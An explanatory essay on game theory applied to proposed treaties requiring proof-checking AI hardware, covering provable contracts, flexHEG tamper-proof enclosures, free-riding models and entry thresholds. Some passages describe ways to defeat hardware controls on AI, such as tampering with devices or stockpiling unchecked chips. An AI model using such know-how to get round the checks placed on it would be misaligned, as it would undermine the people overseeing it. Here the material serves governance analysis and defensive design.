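# Free-riding, holdouts and participation thresholds in agreements to require proof-checking AI hardware

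## The hardware mandate and the problem of states that stay outside

Proof-checking hardware is a proposed type of chip or device that would run a program or take an action only after checking a mathematical proof that the program or action meets a stated rule. Under a hardware mandate, states would agree to legally require that certain powerful chips and devices be built this way. The idea comes from research on keeping very capable AI systems under control. Its supporters want the mandate to apply everywhere, because a program blocked by proof-checking chips would still run on ordinary ones.

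A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. A state that stays outside could let its firms make or use the covered hardware without the checks and still enjoy much of the safety that members' compliance provides. Negotiators have faced the same problem in agreements on pollution and weapons, and scholars have long analysed it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

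### From proof-carrying code to a worldwide rule

In the late 1990s the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a way to run untrusted software safely. As *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) summarizes it, the program's producer supplies a proof that the program satisfies the recipient's safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof without needing to know anything about who wrote the code.

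In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extended proof checking from code to machines. They define proof-carrying code as software that on demand outputs a proof that it meets a formal specification, which is a requirement written in a language exact enough for a machine to check. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks compliance with a specification before it allows an action. Provably compliant hardware, or proof-checking hardware in plainer terms, is any physical device that a provable contract controls. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that cannot be flown into buildings, and a GPU (the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI) that will not run code without a proof. They also want provable meta-contracts, which limit how people may change the other contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure.

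The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a program can check it in a single pass. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, that takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. Finding a proof is harder because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. A two-symbol alphabet gives about a million strings of length 20 and about a trillion of length 40. If a 40-symbol proof splits into two independent halves, the search shrinks to about two million candidates, which is why they expect AI systems that break problems into parts to be good at finding proofs.

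A machine that nobody trusts can search for proofs, because it cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker, however clever it is. People only need to understand the rule and the checker.

A proof shows only that a program meets the rule as written, and nobody knows how to write "don't harm humans" as a formal rule. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that plenty of useful rules are easy to write, such as one that nobody without valid credentials can get into a computer. The checker can also fail, because one with a bug may accept a bad proof. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker for the Linux kernel, and while building it, its developers confirmed bugs in BCF, an existing checker of the same kind. A chip's owner might also open it up and alter it. Tegmark and Omohundro list mathematical models of hardware and of tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

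They nevertheless call this the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that, because a computer has finitely many states, any safety property that cannot be proved must be violated by some sequence of events. A sufficiently capable adversary may then find that sequence. The logical part of this argument holds for an exact model of the machine. The claims that adversaries would find the flaw and that it would be catastrophic are guesses about the world, which a reader can reject while accepting the theorem.

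They ask governments for a global industry standard under which hardware and operating systems run only code that proves its own compliance, with stricter specifications where the risk is higher. They also want a mandate on all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware. It would apply first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind those factories. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires a company to prove a drug safe before selling it, but under their proposal the hardware would enforce the requirement.

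The comparison with the FDA fails internationally, because the FDA has a state behind it and a market that drug companies cannot do without, while a global standard has no such authority. Tegmark and Omohundro set out no plan for getting states to join. They leave governance as an open problem of mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested parties behave well. They suggest that networks of provable contracts could eliminate social dilemmas by making each participant face the costs it imposes on others. That can only work on participants, since a state still deciding whether to install the contracts doesn't yet face those costs.

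### What exists in 2026

Proof checking of this kind exists in software. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) built a formal framework in which an AI agent must attach a proof to every action it requests, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before the action runs. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book an unrated partner hotel. The claim it would have to prove is false, so no valid proof exists and the booking never happens. This is the closest working system to a provable contract, but it covers one agent under one agreement, and a server runs it because both parties chose to use it. *Keel* is a component that its developers hope the maintainers of Linux will adopt.

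No comparable chip is on sale. Chipmakers have instead deployed tools that check where a chip is. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which confirms the identity and location of chips, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and the company will now require some overseas cloud providers to use it.

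Current and proposed American rules also concern who gets computing power, and a chip could satisfy all of them while running any program at all. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre giving companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Chip Security Act would add a duty to fit exported chips with a "chip security mechanism". Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, under which even periodic visits by auditors could count as such a mechanism. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

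*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 proposed mechanisms from currently deployable to speculative. Those an international treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count computations, are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that full development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for such chips to become widespread enough to matter. None of the 20 is a chip that requires a safety proof before it runs a program.

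### Hardware-enabled guarantees

The closest thing on Ansari's list is flexHEG, a design described by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a simpler processor, called the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can optionally destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

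The guarantee processor can issue verifiable records, such as a signed statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, and leave it to people to react. Alternatively, it can enforce rules by refusing to let the chip run a workload that breaks them. In that case, a group of states could hold the keys for updating the rules, much as a provable meta-contract would require, and the chip would stop working if its owner skipped a regular update.

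Like a proof checker, a guarantee processor is a small trusted component that can block a large untrusted one. But it checks facts it can measure or authenticate, such as how many operations are run, which data are used and whose licence applies, and doesn't need a proof of what a program will do. The original idea behind flexHEG was closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's, with rules running entirely on the device and no information going to any authority. Petrie and colleagues, who include its originator, David Dalrymple, now think key parts of that idea are probably infeasible, at least at first. They argue that a chip cannot observe malicious intent, and that nobody can yet define many of the safety properties of advanced AI precisely enough for a machine to test them against a determined opponent. The lack of precise definitions is also a serious objection to a proof mandate, though less so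 for narrow rules like the one about credentials. The computation needed to produce proofs is a further obstacle, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) is largely a study of how hardware might reduce it for cryptographic proofs.

The two designs have the same problem with states that stay outside. Petrie and colleagues concede that even the strictest version of flexHEG could not bind a state that makes its own chips, because that state could go back to making chips without the mechanism. They still think such an agreement could be stable if each major power fears its collapse more than it wants the gains of leaving. Whether that condition holds depends on the states' preferences, which are the starting point for the game theory.

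### Three games between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, must each choose whether to require proof checks. Each cell in the tables below gives A's payoff and then B's, from 1 for a state's worst outcome to 4 for its best. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither state would gain by changing only its own.

Safety from dangerous AI is at least partly a public good, because no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Suppose one state's checks are worth *b* to each of two states and cost the state that requires them *c*. If *b* is less than *c*, neither state will require checks on its own, and if *c* is less than 2*b*, both would be better off if both required them. Together, these conditions create a prisoner's dilemma. The table below shows the payoffs for *b* = 2 and *c* = 3, with 2 added to each to avoid negative numbers.

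| Prisoner's dilemma | B requires proof checks | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires proof checks** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state gets one point more by not requiring checks, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, although both states prefer the top left cell to it. Promises don't help, since a state that believes the other's promise still gains by breaking its own.

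Now suppose a single unchecked data centre is enough to cause the harm. Checks in only one of the two countries then provide little protection, but checks in both benefit each state more than an uncertified industry could. This is the assurance game, or stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to run off after a hare.

| Assurance game (stag hunt) | B requires proof checks | B does not |
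|---|---|---|
| **A requires proof checks** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A does not** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

There are two equilibria, one in which every state requires the checks and one in which none does. A state that expects the others to require them wants to do so too, and it stays out because it fears being the only one.

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. The game fits a world where having no checks at all would be a disaster, but one large state's checks would be enough to prevent it.

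| Chicken | B requires proof checks | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires proof checks** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In both equilibria (leaving aside those in which states choose at random), one state requires checks and the other doesn't. Each would rather be the one that doesn't, so each has a reason to look stubborn and wait for the other to give in.

These games call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can do harm in another. Suppose the payoffs are amounts rather than rankings, and *p* is A's estimate of the probability that B will require checks. A does better by requiring checks when *p* is above one half in the assurance game, and when *p* is below one half in chicken. Good evidence that B is sincere would therefore give A a reason to join the agreement in the assurance game and a reason to stay out in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma the same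 evidence would not change A's choice, because A loses one point by requiring checks whatever the value of *p*.

Tegmark and Omohundro mention prisoner's dilemmas only in passing, and their design does not determine which game governments would be playing. That depends on disputed facts about AI, chiefly how much damage a single outsider could do. Two governments may well disagree about these facts, so one could believe it is in an assurance game while its rival treats the situation as a game of chicken.

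### Refusing, cheating and bargaining

The tables leave out the option to sign and then cheat, which every real state has. Participation is whether a state joins, and compliance is whether a member does what it promised. An outsider can sell unchecked chips openly because it has made no promise not to, while a member has to hide such sales.

Most of the engineering work addresses cheating by states that have joined the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists ways to cheat, including corrupting the factory that makes the devices, tampering with devices after delivery and building up a secret stock of chips without the mechanism. It proposes inspectors in the factories, a registry of chips and data centres, and destructive tests on a random sample. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have about a 63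 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored devices at that stage alone. Proof-checking hardware could make compliance easier still, because a chip that cannot run forbidden code needs less monitoring. But a state that never signed is not subject to inspections and need not use the hardware. Better hardware therefore does little to increase participation except in an assurance game, where proof that the others are complying may be enough to persuade a hesitant state to join.

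Outsiders also differ in what they want. A free-rider wants the agreement to succeed without it. Another holdout may be willing to join but refuse for now because it expects better terms, such as cheaper access to chips or a seat on the body that writes the rules. Only a state whose participation the others badly need can bargain this way. Ansari notes that as of 2023 three companies dominated the making of advanced logic chips: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. A government with one of those firms on its territory could hold up a mandate for years. A small country without a chip industry can free-ride, but the others will offer it little to join.

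To bring in a free-rider, members must compensate it for everything it gains by staying out, or penalize it for staying out. A state that is bargaining for better terms will settle for less, since it would rather join on the available terms than see the agreement collapse. The two are hard to tell apart because a bargaining state has good reason to appear content outside, and once members start rewarding states for joining, free-riders have reason to ask for compensation too.

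## Why voluntary agreements tend to be small or shallow

In the early 1990s, several economists worked out how much a free-rider gains by staying out of a pollution treaty and how many states would join without payments or penalties. Scott Barrett, Michael Hoel, and Carlo Carraro with Domenico Siniscalco all concluded that only a few states would cooperate, even where every state would be better off if they all did. Barrett (1994) found that when many countries share the resource, treaties can do little to improve on having no treaty.

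Nobody can force a state to keep a treaty. An injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but the Court cannot make the offender appear or accept a punishment, as Barrett explained in a text for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member complies because it would be worse off if it cheated or left.

Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). They check each condition one state at a time, holding every other state's membership fixed.

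### Why the number stops at three

Suppose each of *N* identical states chooses how strict to make its proof requirements, *q*. A low *q* might cover only data-centre chips and one simple rule, such as no access without valid credentials. A higher *q* adds more kinds of device and rules for which compliance is harder to prove. Each unit of strictness adopted by any state is worth *b* to every state. Each state bears only the cost of its own strictness, *c*·*q*²/2, so doubling strictness quadruples the cost. This is a reasonable assumption if governments adopt the cheap rules first.

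A state acting alone tightens its rules until the cost of one more unit of strictness, *cq*, equals the benefit to that state, *b*, so it stops at *q* = *b*/*c*. A coalition of *k* members counts the benefit to all of them, so each member goes to *q* = *kb*/*c*. Outsiders stay at *b*/*c* whatever the members do. Other values of *b* and *c* only multiply every payoff by *b*²/*c*, which doesn't affect whether a state joins, so we can set *b* = *c* = 1. Strictness is then 1 for an outsider and *k* for a member.

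Now let an outsider join as the *k*th member. Its own strictness goes up from 1 to *k*, which adds *k* − 1 units to the total. The other *k* − 1 members now take its interests into account too, so each of them tightens by one unit, which adds another *k* − 1. The newcomer's benefit is therefore 2(*k* − 1). Its cost goes up from 1/2 to *k*²/2, an increase of (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/2. It does at least as well by joining if

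2(*k* − 1) ≥ (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/2, which rearranges to (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0.

That holds only for *k* from 1 to 3. A state deciding whether to leave makes the same comparison as one deciding whether to join, so any coalition of four or more would lose a member. When a coalition has two members, a third state is indifferent between joining and staying out. Barrett assumes that an indifferent state joins, which makes three.

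The size of the coalition does not depend on *N*, *b* or *c*. If AI proved more dangerous than governments thought, *b* would rise and every state would tighten its rules, but no fourth state would join. Cheaper proofs would lower *c* and have the same result. The coalition stays small because the benefit of joining grows in proportion to its size, while the cost grows with the square of its size.

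### Ten states

The table below shows this for ten states with *b* = *c* = 1. The FAO text gives the same example with every payoff 400 times as large.

| Members | Strictness of each member | Total strictness | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
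| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

With three members, each member sets a strictness of 3 and each of the seven outsiders sets 1, for a total of 16. Each member gets 16 minus its cost of 4.5, and each outsider gets 16 minus 0.5. A fourth state would get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out. Full cooperation would give every state 50, but a state that left would get 81.5, because the other nine would only lower their strictness from 10 to 9.

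The three-member treaty raises the ten states' combined payoff from 95 to 143, out of a possible 500. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, give a formula for the share of the possible gain that such a treaty achieves. The share is 100 percent for three states, 45 percent for five, 12 percent for ten and about 0.1 percent for a hundred. A hardware mandate therefore has much better prospects if only a handful of states matter, which may be the case while so few can make advanced chips. But every state whose choices affect the danger counts, and that could include buyers of chips as well as makers.

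The coalition stops at three members even though the assumptions favor treaties. Members always keep their promises and agree without difficulty on whatever is best for them jointly. Production also doesn't move to outsiders. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that such leakage makes free-riding more tempting.

Members could pay outsiders to join, but may then gain by leaving themselves. In the ten-state example, a fourth member would lose 1.5 by joining and the other three would gain 2.5 each, so they could easily compensate it. After paying, however, each of the three would have about 13.5 and could get 15.5 by leaving. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991) explored such payments in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, and their 1993 article of the same title concludes that payments can enlarge a coalition,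 even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment. Such commitment is hard to get from governments that are free to leave.

Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts this thesis of small stable coalitions with an optimistic one that draws on cooperative game theory, in which the grand coalition of all states can be stable. He and Parkash Chander showed that, in certain circumstances, the costs can be divided in a way that no group of countries would want to reject. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, accepts this result but argues that enforcing the division is harder than dividing the costs.

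The pessimists' model also has weak points. As the FAO text acknowledges, it is unclear which three states would sign, since each would rather be an outsider than one of the three. The model assumes that each unit of strictness is worth the same wherever it comes from, which suits an AI danger that grows gradually with the amount of unchecked computing. If a single unchecked data centre could cause the whole disaster, the states would be playing something closer to the assurance game, and the limit of three would not apply.

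### Why large agreements tend to achieve little

Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) models states as choosing whether to adopt a measure, not how strict it should be. Suppose each state that adopts a fixed mandate gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3, at a cost to itself of 4. A state adopting alone would lose 1. Two adopters get 2 each, and if either left, the other would drop the mandate too, leaving both with nothing, so both stay. With three members, each gets 5, but a state that leaves gets 6 because the other two still gain by continuing. The agreement therefore stops at two members, even in a world of 150 states where universal adoption would give each 446.

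If the benefit is instead 1 and the cost 149, no group smaller than 150 gains anything by adopting, so if one state left, the others would stop adopting. All 150 therefore join, but each gains only 1.

Members' threat to stop cooperating if another member leaves is believable only when those remaining would lose nothing by stopping. Large coalitions therefore form mainly where there is little to gain, a pattern often called a paradox. Barrett concludes that all the world's states can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

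Cheaper proofs can therefore reduce membership, contrary to what engineers might hope. In the example with 150 members, halving the cost to 74.5 would cut membership to 75. Karp and Simon discuss the same effect and say earlier writers took it to mean that lower costs could be counterproductive. But membership is a poor measure of success here. The 75 members would gain only 0.5 each, while the 75 outsiders would gain 75 each, so the world would be far better off than with all 150 inside.

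Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fits the pattern of small or shallow voluntary agreements even though nearly every country belongs to it. A ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted, so the treaty's own contribution was to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it. The treaty also restricts trade with countries that stay out, which gives them another reason to join.

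A broader difficulty for the theory is that treaties are common. *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) cites a count of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements since 1800, including amendments and protocols. The average one has 25 members, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Charles Kolstad and Michael Toman named this mismatch between theory and practice the "Paradox of International Agreements". Pessimists answer that treaties with many members mostly ask for what states would have done anyway. That is hard to check, because nobody observes what states would have done without the treaty. About 150 countries signed the biodiversity convention at Rio in 1992, but according to the FAO text, this is consistent with the treaty achieving almost everything or almost nothing.

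### Breadth or depth

Governments comply with most of the treaties they sign. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes took this as evidence that states comply because of a norm of keeping their word, and that formal sanctions matter little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states avoid agreements deep enough to tempt anyone to cheat. Barrett's 1998 paper assumes that every member complies, as the Chayeses' norm would suggest, and still finds that coalitions are small. A good compliance record under a future hardware mandate would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing how much the mandate required.

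Karp and Simon credit Barrett and, separately, Michael Finus and Stefan Maus with showing that coalitions with modest aims may outperform those that try to maximize their members' combined payoff. Finus (2004) observes in *Modesty pays* that ambitious coalitions improve only marginally on having no agreement.

The ten-state example shows how a less demanding treaty can help. Suppose a treaty sets each member's strictness at 0.3 times the number of members, instead of the full number. If all ten states join, each adopts a strictness of 3 and gets 30 − 4.5 = 25.5. If one leaves, the other nine relax to 2.7 and the leaver gets 24.8, so no state gains by leaving. Members are as strict as in the three-member treaty, but every state does far better than either members or outsiders did there.

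The treaty's weak point is the members' promise to relax if a state leaves. Once one had left, the other nine would each get 23.5 by staying at 3 but only 21.7 by dropping to 2.7. A state that expects them to stay at 3 can expect 27.5 from leaving, compared with 25.5 from staying in. A broad, shallow treaty of this kind needs some way to commit members to their response in advance. One way is an entry threshold, which leaves every state unbound until enough have ratified.

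A shallow mandate for proof checks might require every state to apply a few easily written rules, such as the one about credentials, to a few kinds of chip. A deep one might cover most powerful devices and include much harder rules, but have only two or three members. Wide membership is the better choice if the main danger is a country with no checks at all, but it might add very little safety if the main danger comes from programs that would pass the easy rules.

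### Moving first, and trading

Some versions of the theory allow larger coalitions. In one of Barrett's 1994 models, a Stackelberg game, members act first and outsiders respond. The order makes no difference in the ten-state example, because outsiders keep their strictness at 1 whatever members do. It matters when each extra unit of safety is worth less than the one before, because outsiders then become less strict as members become stricter, and members who move first can plan for that. In Barrett's simulations of this model, stable coalitions ranged from two states to all of them.

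Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, pointed out that his simulations let emissions fall below zero, so countries could clean up more pollution than they produced. The equivalent here would be a state that prevented more unchecked computing than it had. Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis made a similar correction. When emissions could not fall below zero, both pairs of economists found that agreements had at most four members, according to Eichner and Pethig (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*.

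Eichner and Pethig then added production, consumption, and a world market in fuel and other goods, which the simpler models leave out. With trade, much larger coalitions could be stable when members moved first. But however many states joined, global emissions were only slightly lower than with no agreement. Eichner and Pethig used particular functions and numerical examples, and they warn against reading too much into them. Still, their result is a second reason not to judge a treaty by how many states join.

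### Costs that come in steps

Karp and Simon raise a more basic objection, to the shape of costs that most of this literature assumes. They prove that when benefits are linear and the cost of each further unit rises at a steady or increasing rate, no stable coalition has more than three members. This extends the pessimistic result to more cases. But if the rise slows over some range, a coalition of any size can be stable, and its members may capture all of the available gains.

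They have good reason to expect such slowdowns wherever countries can choose between technologies. In their example, a state can generate electricity from coal, gas or solar power. Suppose gas removes half of a state's emissions at a cost of 0.6, solar removes all of them at a cost of 4.65, and removing all of one state's emissions is worth 1 to every state. Nine states that agree to use solar get 4.35 each. If one left, the other eight would do slightly better by switching to gas, which would leave the departing state with only 4, so it stays.

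If the cost of solar fell by about 2 percent, to 4.55, the remaining eight states would keep using solar after one left. The leaver would get 8, and the agreement of nine would collapse. An agreement of eight would also fail, leaving two states using gas as the only stable coalition. Karp and Simon acknowledge that large coalitions can depend sensitively on particular numbers.

Agreements can stay small even when the cost curve bends only gently. In one of Karp and Sakamoto's examples, the cost of cutting pollution grows as a power of the amount cut. A power of 2 gives an agreement with the usual three members. Their formula still gives three at a power of 1.2, and only five at 1.1, where cost is almost proportional to the amount cut.

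Proof-checking hardware could have stepped costs. Governments might start with software checks, like those in existing systems, and then face the large expense of designing and making new chips. If the members would return to software whenever one of them left, each member's participation would matter a lot. But nobody yet knows where the step would be, and Karp and Simon's example shows how much can depend on its location.

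### Dealing with each other again and again

In the models so far, states decide on the treaty once. Real governments meet repeatedly, so they can punish a cheat later. Suppose all ten states adopt a strictness of 10 and threaten to go back to 1 forever if anyone cheats. If no state cheats, each gets 50 every round. A state that secretly keeps its strictness at 1 gets 90.5 for one round, while the others are still at 10, and 9.5 in every round after that. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if a payoff in the next round counts for at least half as much as one now, and the FAO text shows that this holds for any number of states.

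The threat would solve the problem if governments could be trusted to carry it out. But the punishment hurts the states that complied as much as the one that cheated, since each of the ten gets 9.5 instead of 50. They would soon agree to cooperate again, and a state considering cheating would expect that.

Barrett (1998) therefore looks for punishments that the other states would actually want to carry out. In the best one he finds, the cheat must adopt the mandate while the others suspend it, until they have gone without it as often as the cheat has. Suppose each adopter gives every state 3 at a cost of 4, and one of five states has cheated. The other four get 3 each per round while they punish it, but 11 if they forgive it at once, so they would forgive it and the threat is empty. With only two states, the innocent one gets 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving, so the threat works. Two is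 also the limit when states play only once. In his linear game, the largest number of states that can sustain full cooperation is the same with repetition as without it, or slightly smaller if adopting becomes more rewarding as more states adopt.

Karp and Sakamoto reach a more hopeful conclusion by changing what happens after a departure. In their model, any state can reject the existing agreement, which reopens negotiations with an unpredictable outcome. Small agreements keep failing because each member hopes to free-ride on the next one. But if governments are patient, a large agreement may eventually emerge and last, because the talks that would follow a departure would probably produce another failure. This requires what they call "sober optimism". Governments that are too confident about the next round will abandon a good agreement, while those that have lost hope will settle for a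 mediocre one.

Harstad finds that a treaty can also attract more members by leaving investment out. When an agreement covers both emissions and investment in clean technology, only a few states join. When it covers emissions alone, many more may. In that case, if a state stays out for one round, the others sign a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Countries invest little under a short agreement, because a country with better technology can expect the next agreement to demand more of it. The lost investment also hurts the absent state, which gives it a reason to join. A hardware mandate could work the same way if it set the checks but let each government decide how much to spend on developing them, provided the other members really would refuse to sign a long agreement without the missing state.

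## Entry thresholds that make each signature count

Almost every environmental treaty has an entry threshold, or minimum-participation clause, that states must meet before the treaty binds anyone. *Flexible Integration* (Harstad 2006) cites Barrett's list of 297 environmental treaties, of which only nine lack a threshold. The clause can change what a state gains by staying out. If the treaty cannot take effect without a particular state's signature, that state cannot free-ride, because its refusal would prevent the treaty from taking effect. Game theorists call such a state pivotal.

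### Ten states with a threshold

In the ten-state example, full cooperation was worth 50 to each state, but 81.5 to a state that left. If the treaty needs all ten ratifications, a single refusal stops it from taking effect, so every state keeps its strictness at 1 and gets 9.5. Each state therefore joins, since it gets 50 with the treaty and 9.5 without it.

A treaty with a threshold of six is also stable. With exactly six members, each gets 22 and would get only 9.5 if it left, so all six stay. A seventh state would get 27.5 by joining and 39.5 by staying out, so it stays out. The table gives the payoffs when membership exactly meets the threshold.

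| Threshold | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Payoff if the treaty fails | Average over all ten states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| 6 | 22 | 39.5 | 9.5 | 29 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 9.5 | 40.3 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 9.5 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 9.5 | 50 |

As with the three-member treaty, the model doesn't determine which six states sign, so each has a reason to announce early that it won't join and leave the others to sign. With a threshold of ten, all the states must sign, so there are no places outside the treaty to compete for.

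There is still an equilibrium in which nobody signs, because a state that expects the others to stay out gains nothing by signing alone. With a threshold of ten this shouldn't be much of an obstacle, because a state cannot lose by signing. Its signature has no effect unless all the others sign too, and then it gains 40.5. With a threshold of six, a state can lose by signing. If six others have already signed, it ends up 12 worse off than if it stays out.

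### Choosing the number

Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) used numerical simulations to study ratification levels for a treaty on the greenhouse effect. They found that the best level does not change much with circumstances, and that having a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects. The second finding is surprising because free-riding usually gets worse as a group grows. The example suggests one reason, though not necessarily theirs, which is that when a treaty needs every state, a state that refuses loses more in a larger group. With ten states, each gets 50 if all join and 9.5 if one refuses. With a hundred, the figures are 5,000 and 99.5.

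Black and her co-authors took the threshold as given when they estimated its effect. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why countries that know they will be tempted to free-ride would agree to be bound by one. In their three-stage game, countries set the minimum number of members, then each decides whether to sign, and finally all set their policies.

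A game like this is solved backwards from its last stage. The policy stage produces the ten states' payoffs in the table. At the signing stage, membership settles at the number the threshold requires, so by choosing a threshold the states in effect choose a row of the table.

Carraro and co-authors found that only some of the countries form an agreement, and that the threshold holds it together. They also explain why all countries, including those that don't intend to sign, often accept such a rule. In the example, a state that plans to stay out gets 39.5 if the threshold is six, and 15.5 if there is no threshold and three states sign.

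Which threshold each of the ten states prefers depends on whether it expects to be a member or the outsider. A state that thinks it is as likely as any other to be a member goes by the average and votes for a threshold of ten. A state that thinks its chance of being the only outsider is above about 21 percent does better with a threshold of nine.

Unanimity is also fragile. Suppose that each state, however willing, has a 10 percent chance of being unable to ratify, perhaps because its parliament votes the treaty down. All ten then ratify only 35 percent of the time, and a threshold of ten gives each state an average of 23.6. A threshold of eight succeeds 93 percent of the time and gives 38.1, more than any other threshold. The drawback is that two states always free-ride.

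### Would the others let the treaty fail?

All of this depends on the threat that the treaty will lapse if too few states ratify it. Suppose nine states have ratified a treaty that needs ten, and the tenth refuses. The nine can let the treaty lapse and get 9.5 each, or waive the clause and get 41.5 each. If the tenth state expects them to waive it, it expects to get 81.5 by refusing. It's hard to believe that nine governments would give up 32 each to enforce the clause, and as sovereign states, they could also sign a new treaty among themselves.

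If nine states would waive the threshold clause, eight would too, and so would seven. One state after another could refuse to join without stopping the treaty, until it had only the three members it would have had with no threshold.

The risk of that slide gives the nine a reason to hold firm. They get 41.5 only if none of them copies the refuser. If a waiver persuades the others that refusing is safe, a member may end up with 11.5, barely more than the 9.5 it would get with no treaty. Patient governments might then prefer to leave the treaty unsigned for some years in the hope of reaching 50. This is close to Karp and Sakamoto's sober optimism, and it depends on equally fragile expectations.

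The threat is credible when the remaining states would not want to go on. In the earlier two-state prisoner's dilemma, if the treaty needs both signatures, a state whose partner refuses gets 1 by requiring proof checks alone and 2 by dropping them. It will drop them, and the partner knows this, so the partner signs.

The clause is most useful in the assurance game, where a state whose signature takes effect only when the other has signed need not fear requiring checks alone. Harstad mentions Barrett's suggestion that thresholds may work as coordination devices of this kind. The clause fails in chicken because a state left alone gets 2 by requiring checks and 1 by not requiring them, so it would require them anyway and its rival can refuse without risk.

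With more than two states, costs that come in steps can make the threat believable. In Karp and Simon's electricity example, nine states use solar power, but if only eight took part, they would switch back to gas. A threshold of nine only formalizes what the states would do anyway, though it may help them settle on nine. Negotiators of a hardware mandate would have to find the equivalent number before they could set it as the threshold.

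The hardware might help states commit. If several governments held the keys for changing a chip's rules, as flexHEG's designers suggest, engineers could build chips that enforce nothing until every keyholder has approved. That would make a waiver slower and more expensive but wouldn't prevent one, since nine willing governments could order different chips.

An entry threshold also stops making each state pivotal once the tenth ratification brings the treaty into force. If a state then withdraws, the other nine still get 41.5 by continuing. To keep every state pivotal, the treaty would have to lapse whenever membership fell below the threshold, and the nine would be just as tempted to waive that rule.

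### Thresholds in the laboratory

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let groups choose their own thresholds. They divided 72 people into twelve groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, players had one minute to vote on a threshold from one to six and could watch one another's votes change. The most popular number became the threshold. Players then decided whether to join, and could see how many others had joined or refused so far. If enough joined to meet the threshold, members contributed automatically.

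Each player started a round with 10. Joining a successful agreement cost 10, and in the simplest version each contribution gave every player 4.5. In half the groups every contribution counted, so if all six players joined, each would earn 27, compared with 10 if no agreement formed. In the other half only the first three contributions had any value, so combined earnings were highest with three members, who got 13.5 each, and three outsiders, who got 23.5 each.

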